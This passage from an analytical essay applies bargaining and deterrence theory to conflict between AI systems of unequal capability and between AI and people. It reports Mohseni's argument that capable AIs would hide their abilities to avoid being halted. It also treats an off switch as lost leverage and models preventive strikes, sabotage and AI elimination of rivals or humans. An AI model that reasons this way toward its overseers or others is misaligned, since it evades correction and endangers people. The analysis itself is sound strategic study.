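The last row follows from a general condition that Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives for a wide class of conflicts. Let M(A) and M(B) be what each side can secure now by fighting, M′(B) what B will be able to secure next period, V the value of all present and future output, and δ the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to this one. War follows if

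δM′(B) − M(B) > V − [M(A) + M(B)].

The left side is the growth in B's power over one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount that peace saves. If the game never ends and both sides are very patient, the condition becomes

(p2 − p1)(1 − w) > w.

The starting odds now matter only through the size of the shift. A rise from 0.3 to 0.5, which did not cause war in the two-period game, now causes war if fighting destroys less than about 17%. A rise from 0.3 to 0.8 causes war if fighting destroys less than a third.

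Whether a shift in power is fast enough to cause war depends on how patient the two sides are. Powell's condition is sufficient for war but not necessary, so war can occur even when no single step satisfies it. Suppose B's chance of winning a war rises from 0.3 to 0.8 in ten equal steps, and fighting destroys 10% of what is at stake. If both sides discount the future by 10% a period, those ten periods account for about 65% of the total value at stake, so B can compensate A as it grows, and peace is possible. If they discount it by only 1% a period, the same ten periods account for less than 10% of the value, and A attacks at the outset, although each step is well below Powell's threshold. An AI system with very long-range goals would be closer to the second case.

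Powell's condition also covers first-strike advantages. A side that bargains instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden transfer of power. If attacking adds f to a side's chance of winning and being attacked subtracts f, very patient sides cannot keep the peace when 2f(1 − w) > w. With 10% damage (w = 0.1), a swing of about 11 percentage points between striking first and being struck is enough to make peace impossible for them.

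Powell also describes how war can start without any shift in power. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might cost so much that the United States would have to consider attacking first. In Powell's model, if the two sides are very patient, at least one of them prefers war when their combined spending on defence takes a larger share of output than war would destroy. For example, if two very patient AIs each had to devote 12% of their hardware to guarding against the other for as long as both existed, and a fight would destroy 10% of everything, at least one of them would prefer to fight.

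### When the gap is already wide

Whether a wide gap discourages a preventive attack depends on whether the gap is widening or narrowing. In the two-period game, p2 can exceed twice p1 only if p1 is below one half, so only the side that is currently stronger ever attacks. The wider its lead, the less the other side has to gain on it to provoke an attack. If fighting destroys nothing, a rival with a p1 of 0.3 provokes an attack only if its p2 is above 0.6, but for a rival with a p1 of 0.1 the threshold is 0.2.

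A leader can have reason to attack a rival that is not about to overtake it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies bargaining theory to war between people and AI systems, cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that the preventive motive is much weaker if the challenger is unlikely to surpass the leader. In the model, a smaller shift is also less dangerous, but a leader at 0.9 that will soon be at 0.5 loses a great deal without being overtaken. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, one of Goldstein's examples, aimed to stop a rival from gaining a new source of power.

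A very lopsided fight may also do little damage, as in the contest where both sides chose how much effort to spend. If that effort is the only damage and the sides are very patient, a side attacks an equal rival only if the rival's chance of winning is expected to rise to at least 0.87. The threshold falls to 0.44 for a rival whose current chance is 0.1, and to 0.14 for one whose current chance is 0.01.

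If the gap is widening, the weaker side has the preventive motive, and a large gap makes it less likely to attack. Its chance of winning cannot fall below zero, so a side that is already nearly certain to lose has little more to lose by waiting. With 10% damage and no end to the game, a weaker side whose chance of winning is below about 11% never attacks preventively, however fast its rival is growing. A side with a 20% chance may. A wide gap makes a weaker side that is falling further behind less willing to attack, but it makes a stronger side more willing to attack a rival that is catching up.

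### Concessions that change the balance

When two AI systems bargain over computing hardware, the bargain itself can shift power, unlike in the models so far, because the side that gains hardware can then demand more. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies this problem for states bargaining over territory. In each period, one state proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the previous period.

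Fearon finds that the threatened state concedes territory gradually rather than fighting at once, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. This holds if small transfers of territory change the odds of winning a war only slightly, the territory is finely divisible and neither state is risk-seeking. The demanding state takes pieces just small enough that the threatened state gains nothing by fighting over any one of them.

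Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the target would lose the equivalent of two periods' output from all the territory by fighting, and both sides discount the future by 10% a period. The demanding state then takes 2% of the territory each period, and a target that starts with half loses everything in 25 periods without a war. If territory had no effect on power, the demanding state would take 20% at once and then stop. The target resists more firmly when concessions weaken it, but this only slows the losses.

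Where the process ends depends on the exponent m in the contest formula, which sets how strongly a side's holdings affect its odds of winning. If m is below 1, an extra share of the hardware adds little strength, and almost any starting division moves towards rough equality. If m is above 1, the side that starts ahead grows until the other is gone or nearly gone, so a capability gap that gives one AI a modest lead in hardware could lead to the peaceful elimination of its rival.

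War becomes possible if the disputed object can be divided only in lumps, or if the odds of winning jump, as they might when one state crosses a river and reaches the other's undefended side. Even then, war happens only if one side would rather fight than keep its present share forever. Fearon concludes that rough equality and extreme inequality are both peaceful, while moderate imbalances bring war. A new calculation shows that the range of dangerous imbalances can be wide. With m = 2 and a war in which each side loses the equivalent of 10% of all future output, the side with more hardware prefers fighting when it holds between about 61% and 88% of the total. Its chance of winning is then between 0.71 and 0.98, so the gap becomes safe again only when that side is almost certain to win.

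In Fearon's model, a jump in relative power of any size can cause war if the sides are patient enough. Powell objects that this result depends on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss, which becomes negligible compared with an endless future. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction w of all output, he finds that the jump must be at least w/(1 − w) to make fighting certain, or about 11 percentage points when w is 10%. He considers jumps that large less plausible for territory.

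Indivisible stakes may be more plausible for AI. Servers are easy to divide, but a chip factory isn't. A stolen copy of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) is useful only if it is nearly complete. Goldstein adds two cases, the right to self-improvement, which an AI may want, and an off switch. Any compromise that allows some self-improvement also allows some shift in power, and an AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute.

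### Power shifts between two AI systems

Goldstein expects power to shift from people to AI for three reasons. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's accuracy and the data and computing power used to train it, make further improvement likely as long as companies keep spending. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. And AI systems may do more and more of the work of improving AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. People can foresee this shift and may attack before they fall too far behind. An AI that foresees their attack may strike first.

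This only partly applies to two AIs. In Goldstein's case, one side improves quickly and the other hardly at all. Two AIs may both be improving, and only the difference between their rates changes the odds. If more computing power helps both equally, the improvement that scaling laws predict leaves the gap unchanged.

Self-improvement widens a gap only if its returns are steep enough. If each system's ability grows at a rate proportional to its current level, a system that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If the rate is instead proportional to the square of ability, the same system is 83% ahead by the time its rival has improved fivefold. Copying can narrow the gap, since a laggard that obtains the leader's methods or weights may catch up overnight. That prospect gives the leader, rather than the laggard, a reason to attack early.

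The part of the argument about sudden new abilities applies best to AI systems, because one system may acquire a decisive skill months before the other. Powell's condition covers such a jump, caused by a new training run, because it holds that a shift in power over time can bring war if it is large and quick enough, even if it is smooth. Goldstein cites Fearon to argue that bargaining copes with continuous shifts and may fail with discontinuous ones, but Fearon's result concerns how smoothly power changes with each side's holdings, rather than over time.

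Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He argues that strategic models do not apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side's losses from conflict shrink towards zero as the gap grows. Applied to two AIs, this suggests that bargaining models stop being relevant when the gap is extreme, but that the weaker system is not thereby safe.

### A race between attack and defence

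In a draft known as *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AIs directly. They ask whether the first powerful AI will disable the second before it can protect itself. The leader is ahead by a lag L, an attack takes time A to prepare, and a defence takes time D. The leader can strike at time A, and the laggard is protected from time L + D, so the leader's attack succeeds if

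A < L + D.

Because the laggard starts later, its attack on a leader that is preparing a defence succeeds only if A + L < D. A longer lag therefore helps the leader and hurts the laggard. The time both systems need to become powerful cancels out.

In one of the draft's examples, the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack averages 30 and a defence averages 3, with some uncertainty about each. The leader's chance of success is about 0.3%. With everything else the same, the chance rises to 50% if the average lag is 27 and to 97% if it is 35.

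The leader's decision to attack also depends on what it stands to gain. If it values victory at 1, leaving the laggard alone at 0.5 and a failed attack at 0.3, it attacks when its chance of success is above 29%, which in this example happens once the lag exceeds about 25. If a failed attack is no worse than leaving the laggard alone, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a leader whose attack fails could lose trade with the laggard or face retaliation, but that most leaders would still attack. They expect the laggard to defend itself rather than prepare an attack, because preparing one would leave it exposed if the leader struck first.

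These results suggest that a wider gap makes attack more likely. The draft supports the same conclusion with a case in which neither AI knows which of them is ahead. Each then has to allow for being behind, which makes defence more attractive and attack less so. A gap too small for either AI to be sure which is ahead could therefore be safer than an obvious one.

But the model assumes that the AIs don't bargain, and the other models are mostly about bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the assumption by pointing to a commitment problem. They argue that a laggard has no reason to make concessions if the leader would still gain by attacking after receiving them. This is plausible when the leader could attack quickly and with few losses. If the laggard can do serious damage, or has something to trade that the leader can't simply take, the leader may have good reason to keep a deal,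 and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede in the draft that gains from trade would make the survival of both AIs more likely. The model also treats a completed defence as permanent, so it can't describe a long contest in which the gap keeps changing.

### How large and how fast the gaps are now

No public data measure one AI system's chance of defeating another. But benchmark scores show whether abilities change smoothly or in jumps, and the result depends on how broad the benchmark is.

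The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, it estimated that the index's best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score grew by about 16 points a year, so the overall pace was fairly steady. Scores on single tests can rise much faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation released a test of unfamiliar, game-like environments in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best AI score was about 0.5%. By September, the best score under comparable conditions was 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). If a fight between AIs depended on one narrow skill, such as finding flaws in software, a steady overall trend would be weak evidence that the gap in that skill would change steadily.

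The leading AI model can change within weeks. On 7 September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for the lead at 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were further behind. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) covered the release of one of the strongest. Xiaomi claimed it scored 46.3 on the same index, about 7 points behind the leaders of early September and 12 behind Opus 5.5.

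A lead that keeps changing hands may make conflict less likely, because the side that is behind can expect its turn. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post about rival states that control AGIs, cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington's argument that races in quality are less likely to end in war than races in quantity, because a breakthrough can reshuffle the ranking. Powell's condition implies the opposite if the swings are large. Suppose two very patient systems alternate between a 60% and a 40% chance of winning. Because its advantage is temporary, the system that is ahead attacks if fighting would destroy less than about 17% of what is at stake. If the chances swing only between 52% and 48%, it attacks only if fighting would destroy less than about 4%. Small differences in benchmark scores are therefore reassuring only if they translate into small differences in the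 chance of winning, which nobody has established.

Some evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, though most of it comes from AI developers. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. AI doing a larger share of the work also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, and Epoch's index had not clearly accelerated by September 2026. The data fit Goldstein's premise of sudden shifts in particular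 skills better than a runaway lead in general ability.

### Shifts too fast or too well hidden to prevent

The declining side can attack preventively only if it sees the shift coming and has time to act. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* doubts that either condition would hold if one state's AGI improved itself very quickly. The weaker state would have no feasible first strike, and it might not know that it needed one, because developing an AGI is much harder to detect than testing a missile. The post concludes that a very fast take-off would probably lower the risk of war, although it expects little good from the unchallenged power that would follow. By contrast, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war while one state is still approaching superintelligence.

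A fast shift in capability protects the rising side only if it is quicker than the rival's response. A rival that needs a month to prepare an attack can't stop a shift that takes a week, unless it starts preparing before the shift begins. But two AIs may react to each other much faster than governments do, and the response could be more limited than war, such as sabotaging the rising side's training run.

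Secrecy may even make things worse, because A may attack merely because B might grow stronger. In the endless game with 10% damage, suppose B's chance of winning will either stay at 0.3 or jump to 0.8, and A can't tell which until afterwards. If A is very patient, it attacks as soon as it puts the probability of the jump above about 22%. If it attacks at 25%, three out of four such attacks hit a rival that was not about to grow stronger.

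## Models of deterrence between unequal opponents

A system that is certain to win a fight can still lose more than it gains if its opponent can do enough damage before or after being defeated. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between a state's power to win a war and its power to hurt its enemy. For most of history, an army had to defeat the opposing army before it could do much harm to the enemy's country. A country with nuclear missiles can destroy its enemy's cities even if its own army has already lost. Deterrence depends on the power to hurt, so a side with no hope of victory may still be able to deter its opponent.

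### The attacker's test

Suppose system A is stronger than system B and can either attack or keep the share that a settlement gives it. Let G be what A would gain by attacking instead of settling, before counting any retaliation. Let r be the chance that B's retaliation succeeds, and L the damage it would then do to A. A attacks only if

G > r × L.

Suppose a settlement gives A half of a prize worth 1. A's gain from attacking instead, G, can't exceed 0.5, even if A would win every time without losses. If successful retaliation would make A lose ten times the value of the prize, L is 10, and A has no reason to attack unless r, the chance of such retaliation, is below 5%. Because greater capability can't raise G above 0.5, a wider gap can end deterrence in this example only by lowering r or L.

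In the bargaining models, expected retaliation works like any other cost of fighting. If r is 5% and L is 10, it adds 0.5 to A's cost. Even with a 99% chance of winning, A would then accept as little as 0.49 of the prize rather than fight, so B could keep about half the prize despite having only a 1% chance of winning.

But L can be 10 only if A has a great deal to lose besides the prize, as a government does when it risks its cities over a disputed island. An AI that has an open-ended goal and is disputing control of most of the world's hardware may have little else to lose. If the worst B can do is take away everything A would have won, L is 1, and B's retaliation needs at least an even chance of success to deter A.

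### How a wider gap weakens retaliation

Greater ability helps A attack safely if it lets A find and disable whatever B would retaliate with. Suppose B has hidden copies of itself, any one of which could do the full damage, and A has the same independent chance of destroying each. New calculations give the chance that at least one copy survives to retaliate:

| A's chance of destroying each copy | r with 10 copies | r with 100 copies |
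|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

With ten copies and the 5% threshold, A is deterred whether its success rate is 90% or 99%, but deterrence fails at around 99.5%. A capability gap could therefore widen for a long time without visibly affecting the risk of conflict, then suddenly change it a great deal.

Independence is an optimistic assumption for software, because identical copies have the same flaws. An attacker that finds one flaw may be able to disable every copy at once, so a hundred copies might be no safer than one. B would do better with a few retaliatory systems of different designs, though a less capable system may find it hard to judge which differences would prevent shared flaws.

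The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have examined the same problem for nuclear weapons. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces and found that, under assumptions they considered plausible, it could destroy all of them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued that more accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear arsenals easier to find and destroy. They did not claim that a real first strike was sure to work or that the United States was likely to try one.

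An attacker's doubts about its own first strike can be enough to deter it. Suppose A thinks r is probably 1%, but allows a 10% chance that B has a hidden reserve that would raise r to 80%. The average is 8.9%, so A doesn't attack. If A becomes capable enough to find out whether the reserve exists, it will attack in the nine cases out of ten where there isn't one. In the ultimatum game, a demander that knew more about its target's cost of fighting caused fewer wars, but here better knowledge makes an attack more likely because it removes the uncertainty that deterred A.

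### When both sides have reason to strike first

A partly secure ability to retaliate may be more dangerous than a secure one or none at all. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Even if the burglar only wants to leave and the householder wants him to, each may shoot because the other might, and each knows that the other is thinking the same thing.

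The attacker's test can include this fear. Suppose B's weapons would get through 90% of the time if B struck first, but only with probability r after an attack by A. If A waits, it risks being the victim. With G at 0.5 and L at 10, A prefers to attack once its estimate of the chance that B is about to strike exceeds

(10r − 0.5) / 9.

This leaves out whatever A could still win after absorbing B's strike.

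| Chance that B can retaliate after A's attack (r) | Suspicion at which A attacks |
|---|---|
| 90% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 6% |
| below 5% | none needed |

B has a similar problem. Suppose an attack by A would certainly destroy B, while a first strike by B would have a one-in-four chance of leaving A too damaged to destroy B. B is then more likely to survive if it strikes first whenever it thinks the chance of an attack by A is above 75%. As r falls, A becomes willing to attack on weaker suspicion, and if B understands this, it has more reason to expect an attack. A false alarm that would have been harmless at r = 90% could therefore start a war at r = 10%.

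Neither side gains much from a surprise attack when B's ability to retaliate is secure. If B can't hurt A even by striking first, A has nothing to fear from waiting and B has nothing to gain from a strike. The risk of a fight is highest in between, where B can do great damage if it strikes first but would have little left after an attack by A. If a growing capability gap moved two systems from secure retaliation through this middle position to one where B can't hurt A, the risk would rise before it fell. Fearon's model of territory gave a similar pattern for a different reason, which is that concessions affect future power.

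Schelling concluded that protecting weapons can make peace more stable, because a side whose weapons will survive an attack has less need to strike first. If A, the stronger side, worries more about a panicked first strike by B than about B's ambitions, it has reason to leave B's retaliatory systems alone. B could also arrange to retaliate automatically at the first sign of an attack, but this makes false alarms more dangerous. All of this assumes that B would retaliate after losing, when doing so no longer helps it. Even if B would, the stronger reasoner might not believe it.

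### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known proposal for deterrence in a race for advanced AI. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes deterrence between states, chiefly the United States and China, that are competing over AI.

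In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in reply to critics. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that it might dominate every other state and even escape nuclear retaliation. Its rivals could not trust a promise of peaceful use, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The sabotage might start with covert interference in training runs and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. They argue that the threat is realistic for now because the data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links. The original paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

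Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. MAIM threatens a preventive attack on a rival that is about to pull too far ahead, so a widening capability gap triggers the violence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether such a gap will open. They put China only about six months behind the United States, and add that a laggard could steal the leader's models or protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate without leading in AI. A commenter who defends MAIM under their article agrees that neither state would have much reason for sabotage if both were confident the gap would stay small. But if AI takes over AI research and speeds it up, a lag of a few months could become a large difference in capability. The commenter also counts stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

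The threat of sabotage may not deter a state from continuing its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state that halts its project loses roughly as much as it would through sabotage, while one that continues at least has a chance of success. In a hypothetical example where a project costs 1 and superintelligence is worth 100, the threat of losing the project deters only if sabotage works more than 99% of the time.

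*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage is far less reliable than that. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model, and computing hardware is spread over many sites. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises described in the essay, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The sample is small, and the players were imagining what sabotage could do. But if sabotage only causes delay, a state would have to threaten something worse to deter a rival, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and the risk of a wider war would grow.

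Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. A state that insists on racing would have to spend money on protection, and might develop AI in a less alarming way to avoid the heaviest sabotage. Other states could also infer its intentions from its refusal to back down after limited attacks. These arguments support sabotage as a way to slow a rival and learn about it, which is a weaker claim than that sabotage deters.

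Both sets of critics also doubt that states could tell when to act. AI abilities improve in small steps, so a state can approach superintelligence without doing anything that clearly justifies an attack. The proposed red line is fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that by then a rival might have too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that the remaining steps would take months or years, and argue that vague red lines can work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never said exactly what would bring a nuclear response.

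Rivals must also be able to see each other's progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. MIRI finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

In Mohseni's model of people and AI, highly capable systems can have reason to hide their ability. The model assumes that people would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it, and that such systems are not too common. Let V be what the AI gains from not being halted, and η the chance that testing exposes a deception. Every highly capable AI, including one that shares human goals, hides its ability if doing so loses it less than (1 − η)V. For example, if V is 10 and the chance of exposure is 30%, an AI would accept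 any loss below 7 to look weak. The same reasoning would apply to an AI that is pulling ahead of a rival ready to attack it, so a threat meant to keep the gap small could make the gap harder to detect.

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks reliable retaliation and a clear way to identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because a state acts before its rival's project succeeds and the fear of anonymous sabotage can also deter. Sabotage could still escalate, and Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case the stronger side's threat would deter the sabotage.

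### Whether AI projects should be easy to attack

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Schelling's argument for protecting weapons seems to conflict with this advice, but protecting missiles lets a state retaliate after an attack, whereas protecting an AI project lets it pull ahead without interference. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic missiles would be left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

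Two essays from researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, favour resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict over AI by making the systems that support AI more resilient, drawing on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If a laggard could survive whatever the leader did with its advantage, it would have less reason to attack early. Resilience would therefore make a wide capability gap tolerable, whereas MAIM tries to prevent one.

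Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the widest gaps could be the hardest to manage. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. It would be relying on its nuclear weapons, whose power doesn't depend on its ability in AI. A weak AI system would have no comparable power unless it controlled weapons, infrastructure or something else whose destruction would hurt a stronger system.

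The comparison with two AIs has other limits. A government can find a rival's large data centre by satellite and bomb it before the AI inside is finished. Bombing one site would not destroy a working AI that has spread copies across the internet. States also have decades of experience with each other and usually some trade to protect. The test of whether gains outweigh expected retaliation applies to both cases, but the evidence on MAIM's stability is about governments.

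### What the weaker side can bargain with

Retaliation is only one way for a weaker party to influence a stronger one. The stronger party may also depend on the weaker one, and Mohseni's model of people and AI adds the two kinds of leverage together. Let θ be the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people, and γ the harm they could do as a fraction of what it could produce. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, they can stay as well off as they were before AI only if the share of resources they need for this is smaller than

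(1 − θ) + γ.

Suppose people need a fifth of all resources. If the AI would keep 60% of its productivity without them and they could destroy 10% of its output, their combined leverage is 0.5, which is enough for a deal that gives them what they need. If the AI would later keep 95% and they could destroy only 1%, their leverage is 0.06, and the AI would not accept any such deal. These numbers are invented, and Mohseni assumes rather than shows that both kinds of leverage shrink.

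The formula can also apply when the weaker party is an AI, but the assumption that its leverage shrinks may not hold between two AIs. Mohseni's point that a fixed amount of harm matters less to a more capable AI doesn't cover damage to a fixed fraction of its hardware. If a weaker AI can disable a tenth of the stronger one's servers, the stronger one loses a tenth of its output at any level of capability. The weaker AI's leverage shrinks only if the stronger one also gets better at protecting its servers.

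From the start, an AI may depend less on another AI than on people, because people supply labour and institutions that AI systems can't yet fully replace, while two general-purpose AIs can often do the same work. The weaker AI might still own chips, energy or data that the stronger one needs. Mohseni adds that such dependence helps a supplier only if the buyer can't get the same thing elsewhere. If several identical suppliers compete, each ends up with no more than it would have if bargaining failed. So a weaker AI has leverage if it owns the only suitable chip factory, but very little if it is one of ten renting out similar servers, unless the ten bargain together.

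A weaker party can accept a large loss in a peaceful agreement. Suppose a breakdown of bargaining would leave the weaker AI with 40% of what it had before the two met. The stronger AI has almost all the bargaining power, but it would have to leave the weaker one 30% to keep it working. In Mohseni's model, the weaker AI then gets the larger of the two amounts, 40%. It loses 60% of what it had, even though neither AI attacks or carries out a threat.

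Mohseni recommends that people agree on binding terms with an AI while they still have leverage, because any later device for binding the AI will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. The advice would also suit a weaker AI facing a more capable one, if it can find terms that the more capable system couldn't later evade.

### When the stronger side needs nothing

When the gap is extreme, the stronger system may neither fear the weaker one nor need it. Barnett (2024) argues, in the discussion below his post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, that this gives the stronger side less reason to do harm. In his view, as people lose influence over the world, AIs could eliminate them more easily but would gain less by it. He compares people in that future with today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never stand in the way of anyone else's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments,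 others would have a motive to oppose them.

The comparison leaves out the land that hunter-gatherers live on. Barnett considers a version of this objection, that people clear forests and kill wild animals without hostility towards them. He expects people to fare better than animals because they can negotiate, make agreements and perhaps enhance their own abilities. A less capable AI could probably do all of this too, so this part of his argument applies to it fairly well.

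Steven Byrnes, who argues against Barnett in the same thread, thinks negotiation helps very little once one side has nothing to offer. As AIs stand to lose less from a war against people, the settlement that both sides prefer to war becomes worse for people. Eventually, the AIs might offer them a painless death in return for not resisting. Both sides would still prefer this to war, so under bargaining theory it would be a successful settlement. Barnett replies that people would probably still be better off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth, but he acknowledges that he hasn't fully defended this claim.

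Mohseni accepts that people lose nothing if an AI can get what it wants without taking anything they have. But an AI can leave people worse off without a war by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Supporting people would take only a small share of a wealthy AI's resources, but an AI that doesn't care about them and has an unlimited use for resources would still lose something by doing so.

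These positions differ on which of the stronger AI's gains and losses from an attack shrink fastest as the capability gap grows. A stronger AI gains by eliminating a weaker one if the resources it would take and the threat it would remove are worth more than its losses from fighting, including expected retaliation, plus whatever the weaker AI supplies. Suppose the resources are worth 0.02 and removing the threat is worth 0.2, while the losses from fighting would be 0.3 and the lost services 0.1. The stronger AI would gain 0.22 and lose 0.4, so it doesn't attack. If the gap grows until the threat and the services are worth nothing, the stronger AI attacks only if its losses from fighting are below the 0.02 it would gain in resources, so it would attack at 0.01 but not at 0.03. Barnett explains why the threat disappears, but the losses from fighting may disappear too.

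In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Brennan-Marquez uses relations between species to argue that catastrophe is unlikely. People protect bees because they pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and hardly notice plankton. Greater capability would make jellyfish easier to destroy, but might also make them easier to avoid. Brennan-Marquez concludes that capability alone gives no reason to expect elimination more often than cooperation, avoidance or indifference.

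The point about avoidance is sound, but the examples give little idea of how often avoidance would happen. Brennan-Marquez counts the many species that people ignore, most of which don't compete with people for anything. Two AIs that need the same chips and electricity are more like a farmer and the animals living on land he wants to plough. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that indifference has been destructive for many rainforest species, whose habitat people wanted for other purposes. Usefulness can also end, and Mohseni gives the example of American horses and mules, whose numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

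Barnett also suggests that AIs could adopt a norm against harming less capable agents, because an AI that is strong today may be weak compared with its successors. People similarly protect the old because they expect to become old themselves. This argument fits AIs better than it fits people and animals. Byrnes objects that if agents don't value a norm for its own sake, it lasts only as long as someone can enforce it, including against the enforcers. The motive Barnett describes would also be strongest when AIs often overtake one another. A system so far ahead that it never expects to be overtaken would have little reason of this kind to spare weaker agents.

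## Arguments about threats between reasoners of unequal skill

Two AI systems can be equally strong and still differ in how well they reason. Suppose A and B control the same amount of hardware and could do each other the same damage, so each would win a fight half the time, but A is much better at predicting what an opponent will do, devising offers and seeing through lies. The rate of executed threats is the rate at which threats are made, times the share refused, times the share of refused threats carried out. Whether the gap in reasoning makes executed threats rarer depends on how it changes these three factors.

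The gap could plausibly raise the rates of threats and follow-through while lowering the rate of refusal. A skilled reasoner finds more openings for a profitable threat, picks targets that are likely to give in, and is better at binding itself to do what it threatened. With invented rates, the effects nearly cancel:

| | Threat made | Target refuses | Threatener follows through | Executed threats per dispute |
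|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Large gap | 90% | 10% | 90% | 8% |

If the other two rates are 90%, the capability gap makes A carry out fewer threats only if it lowers B's refusal rate below about 12%. If B still refused 20% of threats, A would carry out a threat in 16% of disputes. Nobody has measured these rates in AI systems, so the arguments are about the mechanisms behind them.

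### How well the threatener predicts

The main reason to expect fewer executed threats is that when a target refuses, the threatener gets no concession, and carrying out the threat leaves it worse off. A system that could predict refusals perfectly would threaten only targets that would give in, so it would never have to carry out a threat.

Imperfect prediction may not help, though. Suppose 40% of targets would refuse any threat and the rest would yield. A gains 1 if the target yields. If the target refuses, A follows through at some cost to itself. A predicts each target's response before deciding whether to threaten it. New calculations give the share of disputes that end in an executed threat:

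| Accuracy of A's predictions | Following through costs A 0.5 | Costs 0.1 | Costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a guess) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 8% | 40% | 40% |
| 95% | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Wherever the table shows 40%, A threatens everyone, including the targets it expects to refuse. At 80% accuracy, a target that A expects to refuse still yields 27% of the time, so the threat is still worth making if A loses only 0.1 by carrying it out. Greater ability could both make A's predictions more accurate and reduce what it loses by carrying out a threat. A system that went from 80% accuracy and a loss of 0.1 to 99% accuracy and a loss of 0.01 would carry out threats as often as before.

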